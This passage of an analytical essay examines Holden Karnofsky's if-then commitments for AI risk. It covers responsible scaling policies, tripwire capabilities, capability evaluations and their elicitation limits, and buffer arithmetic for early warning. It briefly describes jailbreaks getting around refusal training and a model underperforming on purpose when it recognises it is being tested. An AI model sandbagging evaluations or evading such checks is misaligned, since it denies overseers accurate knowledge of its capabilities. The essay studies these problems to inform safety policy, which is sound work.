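# Holden Karnofsky's If-Then Commitments and Their Dependence on Detecting AI Capabilities Early

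## What Karnofsky proposed in 2024

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule about AI models that do not exist yet. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work until they are. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI safety researcher, explained the idea to a general policy audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. He calls capability X the tripwire capability, and AI companies tend to speak of capability thresholds. Protections Y, or mitigations, are measures that lower the risk, such as blocking harmful requests or securing the model against theft. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, and a regulator can impose the same rule by law.

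Karnofsky was concerned with catastrophic risks to international security, chiefly from chemical and biological weapons and large cyberattacks. He thought the models of 2024 were too weak to pose such risks, but that this could change quickly and unpredictably. Requiring strict protections for every model would burden many harmless ones, but waiting for proof of danger could mean starting too late, because some protections may take a long time to develop. An if-then commitment specifies the protections in advance, and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) determine when they are required.

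### From company policies to a general framework

The idea began as advice to companies. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, on a new kind of document, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). In an RSP, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improve. METR credited much of the intellectual content of the founding text, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), to the researcher Paul Christiano and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language. In *We're Not Ready*, published that October, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get companies to adopt such policies.

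Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the idea. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with a "beta" Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The three frameworks differ in how firmly they commit the company to a particular response when a model reaches a given capability or risk level. Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to scale up models exceeded its ability to protect them. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical and promised to deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigations. Google DeepMind listed critical capabilities and possible protections, but would decide case by case which protections to apply to which capabilities.

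On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this sort before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company was to specify when a risk becomes intolerable. If mitigations could not keep a model below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

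Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitment" to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024. The paper calls on companies to promise specific safety measures for specific "red-line" capabilities as a stopgap until regulation is complete. The regulation it proposes goes much further, with requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, government power to license or halt development, and a burden of proof on developers to show that their plans are safe. Karnofsky gives the voluntary commitments a larger role. In his account, companies use them to find out which rules are practical, and regulators later enforce the ones that work.

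He wrote the paper as a visiting scholar at Carnegie, which he joined in April 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) described his work as a framework for getting early warning signs of key risks, together with precommitments to have protections ready by the time the risks arrive. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of a major AI company. She is Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When a reader pressed him, he acknowledged "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", and added that the measures he advocates would, if anything, probably lower the value of the companies' shares. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its RSP. Anthropic (2026) released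 a substantially changed third version of that policy in February 2026.

### The worked example

Most of the Carnegie paper works through a single case, in which an AI model helps people make chemical or biological weapons. Few people could make such a weapon that kills on a large scale, and very few of those would want to. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus, and notes that others might put the number lower. A human expert giving dedicated, interactive advice might be able to guide a beginner through the work. If an AI model could take the expert's place, anyone with access to the model would have such an adviser, and the number of people able to deploy such a weapon would multiply. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis and allows that tight controls on materials, including controls on DNA synthesis, might stop people from making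 the weapon however good the advice.

The tripwire in this example is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes the actor as someone who likely has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise or experience in the field. He counts a chance above 10 percent, for example, as substantial. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers estimates of the losses from Covid-19 and earlier pandemics for comparison.

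Numbers like these make the tripwire testable, at least in principle. Vaguer wording would cover everything or nothing, since almost any chemistry textbook "helps" with weapons in some sense. With the parameters set, researchers could in theory recruit people who fit the description, give some of them the model, and count how many succeed. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment, so Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper lists substitutes, from laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins down to simple question-and-answer tests.

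If a model has the tripwire capability, its developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the model where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can copy them and run the model on suitable computers.

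Neither protection is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that anyone would solve the problem by a given date. Even a model immune to jailbreaks would be unsafe if stolen, because whoever holds the weights can undo the refusal training. Open models have the same problem because their developers publish the weights. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding open release above the tripwire, but he thinks the benefits of open models are large enough to leave the question undecided.

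If the protections are not ready, the developer should not deploy the model or even store it. Avoiding storage is hard once the model has been trained, so Karnofsky writes that in practice this likely means pausing development when there are signs that the tripwire is near. For the same reason, companies build in a buffer by setting their tests to trigger action somewhat below the level they think is dangerous.

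Company policies already contained similar commitments. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of security and misuse protections for models that might substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons as the first concern. OpenAI's "high" level for weapons risk described nearly the same tripwire as Karnofsky's, but for a user with some basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course.

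### A bargain between the worried and the sceptical

People are polarised over whether AI will become this dangerous soon, and Karnofsky's chief political argument is that they can agree to the same commitment without settling that question. Those who think the capability is imminent can expect the commitment to produce important protections soon, while those who think it is decades off, or will never come, can expect little more than some tests.

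METR had made this pitch a year earlier, both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. It added a condition in parentheses: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" The bargain depends on the tests' accuracy because each camp accepts it expecting the results to confirm its own view of the danger. Tests that miss a real danger would not trigger the halt that the first camp is counting on, and repeated false alarms would burden the sceptics with protections that nobody needs. METR admitted that it could not be sure of building tests that avoid both errors.

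Karnofsky expected commitments to have some benefits even before any model reached a tripwire. Evaluation designers would have a specific question to answer, and companies would have a reason to plan. A company that expects the tripwire capability in a certain number of years knows when its security and misuse teams have to be ready. Anthropic had reported that several of its teams had to greatly speed up hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 on time. This planning benefit depends much less on the tests than the bargain does, because a deadline that people believe in can lead a company to change its budget even if nobody can measure exactly when it falls.

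Karnofsky outlines one possible timeline. Over the first one to two years, more companies, and perhaps governments and civil society groups, publish voluntary commitments, while those that already have them run the tests, build the protections and learn what is practical. The emphasis then moves to formal industry standards and outside auditors who check that companies keep their commitments. Once practices are mature enough for standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers can turn the proven ones into regulation. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

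### What Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping", since there had been little discussion of any of this before late 2023. He said that many of the tests and protections of 2024 might look ill-conceived after another year or two. He also warned that no one should assume if-then commitments would be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He nevertheless proposed starting anyway. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published in December 2024, Karnofsky (2024) argued that risk management should copy the AI industry's habits of early release and repeated improvement. This is a sensible way to learn when mistakes do little harm. It is less reassuring when the first serious mistake might be the catastrophe, so it depends on the early versions being applied only to weak models.

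He also did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. Any given capability also gets cheaper to produce over time, so more developers can reach it and it becomes less likely that all of them will follow the same rules. He concluded that the framework would need regulation and probably international coordination, with stricter rules than the companies would write for themselves.

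Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability. A model that fails a test may pass it with a different prompt, better tools or further training. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, but they cannot know that they have found it. Later improvements may also add abilities to a model that its developer has already released. Bengio and colleagues had already concluded that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably exclude one, so decisions that rest on them need large safety margins. Karnofsky accepted that his framework could probably never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

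If-then commitments do not cover some risks. Harms that build up through many small incidents offer no clear tripwire, and Karnofsky thought it better to notice and respond to them as they come. There may also be dangers no one has thought of. He hoped that precautions against known risks would happen to help with some of these, since strong security for model weights would help against many threats besides the one that prompted it.

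The last problem is that if-then commitments may give careless developers the lead, if they continue past a tripwire where careful developers stop. Karnofsky proposed an escape clause that lets a developer drop its commitment if competitors do not keep to similar ones. In his sample wording, a company "may cease adhering to these commitments" if an actor outside them "is close to building more capable models than ours". The fuller version he quotes from METR requires the developer to have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, to have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, and to tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its own scaling is no longer safe. The short version is much weaker, since a company could invoke it merely because it was about to lose its lead. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that this kind of competition was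 not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments.

### The conditions the plan needs

Karnofsky's argument implies a chain of four conditions that must hold for the plan to work, though he does not list them in one place.

1. Warning signs exist. Some easier skill, a precursor capability, has to appear before the dangerous one, or the dangerous one has to grow gradually enough to be visible on the way. If it arrives whole between one model and the next, there is nothing to catch.

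2. Tests can find the signs. The testers must measure the right skill, elicit it well, and do so often enough that a model does not pass through the warning range between two rounds of testing.

3. The warning lasts longer than the protections take to build. Suppose the tests give twelve months' notice and the protections need eighteen. The developer is then six months short, and only a delay can make up the difference. The building time is itself uncertain, since one of the two protections in Karnofsky's own example required the solution of an open research problem.

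4. Someone acts on the result. A person with authority has to accept an ambiguous test as a warning, pay for the protections and, if they are late, hold back a valuable product while competitors go on selling theirs. In 2024 that person worked for the company that had made the promise, with little outside oversight and, if the company had written one in, an escape clause to hand.

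## How tests are meant to show that a dangerous capability is near

A developer that has made an if-then commitment needs to know whether its model has the tripwire capability or is close to it. To find out, testers give the model tasks and see how well it does, since looking at the weights does not reveal the answer. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes four kinds of test for its weapons example, of which companies in 2024 mostly used the cheapest.

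### Four kinds of test

The ideal test would be an experiment in which novices try to produce and release a particular weapon, though nobody could responsibly run it. All of them would have basic equipment, textbooks and a search engine, but one group would also have the AI model, while a control group would not. If the group with the model succeeded reasonably often, and more often than the control group, the model would have the tripwire capability. The control group would let researchers separate the model's contribution from that of the textbooks.

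A safe version of the trial replaces the weapon with a harmless stand-in. Participants might work with a pathogen that does not spread among humans but poses similar technical difficulties, and might attempt only the hardest steps. Even so, such trials are slow and expensive, and they were not the usual method in 2024. Researchers have since completed a controlled trial of how much AI helps novices.

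Researchers can also ask a human expert to play the part of a future AI model. Novices in one group send the expert questions over a chat service, while the control group works without that help. Researchers learn which steps beginners fail at and when advice helps them most, though the trial doesn't measure any existing model. They can then use the transcripts to build quick tests for AI models. If a participant sent the expert a photograph of work that was going wrong, for example, testers can show a model the same photograph and compare its diagnosis with the expert's.

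Karnofsky mentions as a side benefit that these trials might show whether the threat is real, but this may be the best reason to run them. If novices fail to produce the weapon even with a good human adviser, a model that only matches the adviser would not enable them to produce it either, and the tripwire is set at the wrong level of capability.

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. The model answers questions about chemistry or biology, or helps a person answer them. Anthropic's 2024 report on its Claude 3 models, which Karnofsky quotes, describes both methods. The company gave the models multiple-choice questions, and it compared people who had a model without safeguards with people who had only internet search. Those with the model were slightly more accurate and took less time.

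### Why cheap tests reassure only while models fail them

Question sets are useful because they are easier than the dangerous task. Anyone who can advise a beginner on weapons production can presumably answer ordinary questions about biology, so a model that answers them worse than a person with a search engine is unlikely to be a good adviser. But answering them all correctly doesn't show whether the model is a good adviser, because it might know the textbook and still be unable to tell a beginner why a culture keeps dying.

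Even the reassuring result rests on assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers should have to state and defend them. One assumption is that the easier skill is necessary for the dangerous one. If the test designers overlooked a route to the weapon, a model could fail their test and still help someone along that route. Another is that the model failed because it cannot do the task, not because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools.

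A pass can mislead as well, because the model may be repeating something it has seen. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe this problem in tests of whether a model can discover security flaws in software. The model may remember the solution if the flaw is in its training data, or find the solution online if it is not. Testers can cut off internet access, but the test then resembles the threat less closely, because real attackers have that access.

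Anthropic handled this by setting a low threshold. It said in its Claude 3 report that strict pass marks were hard to define, so a model that passed the threshold would trigger a review. Experts would read the transcripts and judge whether the danger was real or the threshold too cautious. This is a reasonable use of an inexpensive test, since it saves the experts' time for the models that might need review. It also means that once models start to pass, the decision depends on how the experts interpret the threshold.

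### Limit evals

In 2024 the thresholds gave those experts little guidance because they left "a lot of room for interpretation", as Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Google DeepMind's referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance", and no company had explained how it chose its thresholds. Karnofsky did not blame the companies, since thorough research might have taken years. The vagueness did little harm while models were weak, because a model that fails easy questions falls short of the threshold on almost any reading.

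Karnofsky proposed limit evals for when models would pass easier tests. A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that someone could, in principle, run within a year or so and use for important decisions. In the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon.

A model that passes the hardest practical test might still lack the tripwire capability, because success under controlled conditions does not guarantee success in the world. But since no harder practical test would remain to settle the question, Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume "a strong possibility" that the model has the capability, and bring in the burdensome protections. Without this default to caution, a developer could answer every worrying result by asking for a better test.

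Limit evals also give the designers of cheap tests a definite target. The designers need only argue that a model must be able to answer their questions to pass the limit eval, and researchers can check this by running both tests on the same models at least occasionally. Without a limit eval, the designers would have to argue that the questions measure a skill needed for a real attack, which nobody can check.

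Karnofsky sketched limit evals for six candidate tripwires: advising a non-expert on a basic chemical or biological weapon, helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging ones, making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services, dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research. He chose capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could plausibly cause tens of billions of dollars in damage or more. He presented the list as a starting point for discussion and said that further analysis might remove some of them.

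The tests Karnofsky suggests vary a good deal in difficulty. For persuasion, an expert would design a campaign around the model, and researchers would use randomly assigned volunteers to compare its cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing. That could be fairly quick and cheap. For cyber operations, specialists as skilled as those a middling state employs would use the model to attack consenting organisations and report how they got in. AI research is harder to test, because a realistic project can take months and a large computing budget before anyone knows whether it worked. Karnofsky suggests that developers also watch whether their own progress is speeding up, although they may already have passed the tripwire by the time this is clear.

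For advanced weapons, he cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The laboratory wanted to know how easily another country could do the same.

### What a failed test cannot rule out

A model can fail a limit eval, as it can fail a question set, because the testers did not draw out its full abilities. This is the main objection to any plan that relies on tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. Karnofsky had already conceded that a model's failure at a task proves little. Like most critics of this class of policy, Barnett and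 Thiergart address the companies' frameworks and do not name Karnofsky's paper, but his plan also depends on inferring from a model's failure that it lacks an ability.

Their best example comes from computer security. A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has set aside for it, and sometimes take control of the program. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of these flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software through which a model uses tools and works step by step. The model's score rose, without any retraining, to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with repeated attempts. A developer who relied on the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless in this respect. Repeated attempts are a fair measure here because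 a hacker can often retry with little effort, but they would be less fair for laboratory work in which every failure uses up weeks and materials.

GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, and testers now know much more about scaffolding. But the underlying problem has continued in another form, because developers keep finding ways to get more from a given base model (the model after its initial training on text). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted on 30 November 2026, Ivanov compared publicly downloadable reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose over time, at 52 percent of the speed of the best such models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. These gains include the effects of further training, so they don't measure only what testers miss, but they suggest that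 a test result can go out of date even if nobody builds a better base model.

A model might also perform badly on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested.

Karnofsky's answer to the elicitation problem is partly that developers should put more effort into elicitation, by bringing in researchers experienced at getting strong performance from models and giving them time and resources. He also relies on the buffer, which makes developers act early. Company policies already contained versions of both ideas. OpenAI planned to test models that it had specially trained for a given misuse, with no protections in place. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that it was not currently possible to truly set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, so the company should use close to its best elicitation methods.

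The two sides therefore agree on the basic limitation but disagree about how much it matters. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, testers only have to find what an attacker could find, not everything a model could ever do. Testers can also have large advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further. A well-funded testing team should usually find whatever an amateur could, but it might miss something that a state with its own specialists would find.

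These advantages disappear if the attacker has the weights, because an open or stolen model gives outsiders nearly the same means of elicitation as its developer. This creates a circular dependency in the plan. Strong security for the weights is one of the protections that a test result is supposed to trigger, but the result is reliable only if attackers cannot already get the weights and improve on the testers' work. A developer can avoid this problem by securing its models well before test results trigger the requirement, but it must then spend money on security while the tests show no danger.

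The concession does not cover models that might act harmfully on their own. Testers would then have to find what the model itself could do, including by methods no human has thought of, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way to be confident that they had. They also doubt that easier skills that could serve as a warning must appear before dangerous ones. AI research may be a partial exception. A company has strong commercial reasons to get as much useful research from its models as it can, so it is less likely to overlook that ability than an ability to make weapons.

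Acting early helps if testers underestimate a model's capability by less than the safety margin. A jump from 5 to 71 percent would exceed most margins, although it came from comparing an early general benchmark with a specialised effort. Skilled testers who try many approaches and see a model fail badly with all of them have some evidence, though not proof, that it lacks the capability. How strong that evidence is remains a matter of judgment, and the two sides disagree about what to do. Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests, while Karnofsky would let it continue under a commitment that everyone knows is imperfect. Anyone who thinks a single missed capability could be catastrophic and may be close has good reason to prefer the stricter rule. But that rule would also have halted the development of models that turned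 out to be harmless, since few of these assumptions could be justified in 2024.

### Who should set the thresholds

Weak tests make it harder to turn company promises into law. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, supports if-then commitments and credits Karnofsky as one of their developers. He likes that the rules take effect only when there is evidence of danger. He thinks governments should require companies to write and keep such commitments, as the California bill SB 1047 would have done, because companies under competitive pressure will otherwise ignore them. But he considers it "premature" to put specific tripwires into law while so little is known about which capabilities to look for and how to test for them.

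Hashim's compromise leaves companies to define the thresholds that will constrain them, and many experts distrust that arrangement. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest of all 98. The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds (1.56).

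They also agreed that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21). Respondents from the private sector were less worried about this, averaging 0.67 against 1.46 for everyone else. The survey cannot show whether they knew more about the tests or had more to lose from doubts about them. Most respondents wanted capability thresholds to determine when extra protections are needed (1.21), but support was weaker for using them to decide whether to pause development (0.50), and opinions on that were among the most divided in the survey. The organisers caution that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, so the results may overstate how desirable respondents found them.

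Gekker and colleagues, who design security tests at the company Pattern Labs, propose that thresholds be clear enough for experts looking at the same results to be able to agree on whether a model has crossed them. Any argument about what a threshold means should happen while the test is being designed, because once a model is ready for release, it is easy to interpret a vague threshold in the developer's favour. This safeguard does not need perfect elicitation, and a regulator could require it without choosing the thresholds itself.

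### The dispute over a single yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids much of the work of designing dangerous-capability tests. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that AI companies should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to each fragment of text that comes next, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

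According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. That corresponds to a fall in perplexity from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. This is an if-then commitment that uses a number instead of a tripwire capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in a follow-up essay on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

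Testers can calculate perplexity without any special skill in prompting, and it leaves little room for argument about what counts as "meaningful" assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as a good candidate for one measure among several. He quoted a METR employee who was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing AI development but thought it much better than counting computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. But perplexity is not tied to any particular danger, so a company cannot tell from it whether a model can help a novice make a weapon.

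Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to The Rupture Brief, he warned that if companies capped only the earlier stage, they would do more reinforcement learning, and that this might be more dangerous. In his figures, a limit based on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 as equals, because both have almost the same loss, about 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

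Ivanov estimated that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress if his results for open models also held for the leading companies' models. He was far from certain that they would. The companies' loss figures also can't currently be compared, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, but Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

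## How much warning the buffer gives

A developer has to act before its model reaches the tripwire, whichever yardstick it uses, because the model may pass the tripwire between two tests and someone could steal the weights as soon as the model exists. A larger buffer means the developer acts earlier.

Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes in his Carnegie Endowment paper, gave a numerical size for its buffer, while Google DeepMind promised only an "adequate safety buffer".

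### A sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval

Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It planned to test at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue during the tests, since serious tests take time and may require extra training of the model.

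If the dangerous level is 6 units of effective compute and the trigger is 1, the worst case starts with a model that tests just below 1 unit and does not set off the trigger. By the next test it has grown fourfold, to just below 4 units. The trigger now fires, but another 1.5-fold increase would bring the model to the dangerous level. In general, the worst-case margin is the buffer divided by the testing interval. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling, so a sixfold buffer would have left a threefold margin.

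The 1.5-fold margin also has to cover errors in the tests. Suppose the tests understate capability by a factor e, so that a model appears to have only 1/e of its actual effective compute. The trigger then fires at e units instead of 1, and the worst case moves from 4 units to 4e. The scheme holds only while 4e is at most 6, so e can be at most 1.5. An error that large uses up the whole margin and leaves none for the training that continues during the tests.

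The size of e in practice is hard to estimate. The jump from 5 to 71 percent on software flaws, described in the previous section, does not give a value for e because it measures test performance rather than compute. But Barnett and Thiergart also cite improvements made after training that let models perform at the level of much larger ones. An improvement equivalent to a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute would use up Anthropic's worst-case margin, and it could come after the last test.

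### From compute to months

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, an m-fold margin lasts 12 × ln m / ln g months. The table shows the result for three illustrative growth rates, which are not estimates of the actual rate.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Full sixfold buffer | Worst-case 1.5-fold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 16 months | 3.5 months |
| 10-fold | 9 months | 2 months |
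| 100-fold | 5 months | 1 month |

At tenfold growth, the developer gets the full nine months only if it runs a test just as the model reaches the trigger. If the model is equally likely to reach the trigger at any time between two tests, the average warning is a little under six months.

The table includes a 100-fold row because growth may speed up. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They find it plausible that AI systems will speed up their own development by automating research, which would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. A buffer measured in compute would still trigger at the same point, but the developer would have less time to respond.

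A developer could get more time by using a larger buffer, but more harmless models would then need the protections. Testing more often would also increase the worst-case warning, though it would mean more work for the testers and could not extend the warning beyond the full buffer.

### When tests miss by chance

In its calculation, Anthropic assumes that tests may understate a model's capabilities by a fixed factor. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat detection as a matter of chance. They place danger on a single scale, with tests spread along it that can each show a model has reached a certain level. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has shown. A model always fails tests for levels above its true one, so there are no false alarms, but it may also fail tests for levels it has reached.

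How often this happens depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r, which is the rate of detection per unit of the scale. If r is constant, the chance that the tests miss everything along a stretch of length b is exp(−rb). This gives a rule for the buffer. If the trigger lies b units below the dangerous level, the probability that it has fired by the time the model becomes dangerous is

1 − exp(−rb).

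For a 95 percent chance of a warning, exp(−rb) must equal 0.05, so b must be ln 20 / r, or about 3/r. The buffer must therefore be about 6 units long if the sensitivity r is 0.5, and about 1.5 units if r is 2. These values of r match the weaker and stronger of two examples from Bova and colleagues, which use a scale from 0 to 10. The units are arbitrary, so the 6 here is unrelated to Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

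In this model, the developer's estimate lags behind the true danger by about 1/r on average, or 2 units in the weaker example. A buffer of that size would give a warning in time in only 63 percent of cases. A developer that wants to be fairly sure of a timely warning needs a buffer about three times as large.

The tests also have to stay sensitive across the whole buffer. In the weaker example, with the trigger at 5 and the top of the scale at 10, the chance of no warning is just under 10 percent. It rises to 40 percent when Bova and colleagues lower the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. They conclude that a developer with a fixed budget should split it between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

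Competition may push developers the other way. In one simulation, market pressure quickly reduces spending on new tests. The early tests still track danger well for a time because the initial investment was large, so outsiders who judged them by that record would trust them most shortly before they failed. Just after the threshold, the estimates fall far behind the actual danger.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. It puts capabilities on a single scale, which has no obvious place for a model that is good at biology and poor at hacking. It also assumes no false alarms, so it ignores a drawback of longer buffers, which is that they impose protections on more models that are harmless. A constant r means that each further stretch of the buffer gives testers a fresh chance to detect the capability. But if they do not know how to get the model to perform, or if it underperforms on purpose,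 they may miss the capability at every level for the same reason, and a longer buffer will help little. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that r is hard to infer from published tests. The formula is useful for seeing how quickly weak tests increase the buffer a developer needs, but Anthropic cannot use it to determine whether sixfold was enough.

### Whether a warning sign comes first

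Both calculations assume that something detectable comes before the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot justify this assumption and describe two ways it could fail.

The precursor capability can appear first and still give no warning if the gap between it and the dangerous capability is shorter than the testing interval. Suppose the precursor appears at one-third of the dangerous level and the developer tests at every fourfold increase. If one test comes just before the precursor appears, the model will be past the dangerous level by the next. More frequent testing would solve this problem.

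In the other case, a single cause produces the precursor and the danger at the same time, so no testing schedule would help. For example, a better elicitation method might improve a model's performance on the easy and the dangerous task at once. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model may narrowly fail at every component of a dangerous task, so that the component tests show nothing alarming, and then pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

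Their argument is about what could happen, and they give no example of a dangerous capability that arrived without warning. Google DeepMind's approach, as Shah and colleagues describe it, instead relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They base this on how AI has progressed so far.

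Even if general capabilities improve gradually, there may not be a warning before a particular dangerous capability appears. A weapons project may fail until the AI model advising it can solve the last difficult step, so a small general improvement could make a useless adviser dangerous. Gradual improvement makes warning signs likely, and tests of the separate steps might detect them, but only if the testers had identified the right steps.

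Karnofsky's own *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) bears on this dispute because it describes how quickly models overtook tests that researchers expected to last. The designers of MATH, a set of competition problems, thought that human-level scores would require new kinds of breakthrough. With only minor changes in method, scores soon rose far beyond the most aggressive predictions of a group of specialist forecasters. On GPQA, a set of science questions, experts who had or nearly had a doctorate scored 65 percent, and a model reached 59.5 percent four months after publication. An economics professor who had bet that no AI would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029 conceded three months later.

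Karnofsky sees this as a reason to prepare early, but it is also a problem for any fixed buffer. A developer that chooses a buffer to give itself a certain amount of time is forecasting how fast capabilities will rise, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that speed.

These cases are better evidence that warnings will be short than that there will be none. The forecasters were wrong about dates, and a capability can arrive years earlier than forecast even if it grows smoothly with effective compute. In that case, a buffer measured in compute would still give warning before the danger, but fewer months of it. Karnofsky also notes that researchers tend to design benchmarks that are neither easy nor out of reach for the models of the day, so some of the rapid progress results from that choice of difficulty.

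A missed warning matters more for some threats than for others. If the threat is misuse by customers, the developer can test the finished model and withhold it until the protections are ready. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work, provided nobody steals the model first. It would not work for a model that might act harmfully on its own, because training it and using it internally could already be dangerous. The buffer therefore matters most for protections that must be in place before the model exists, above all the security of its weights.

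### Warning time against building time

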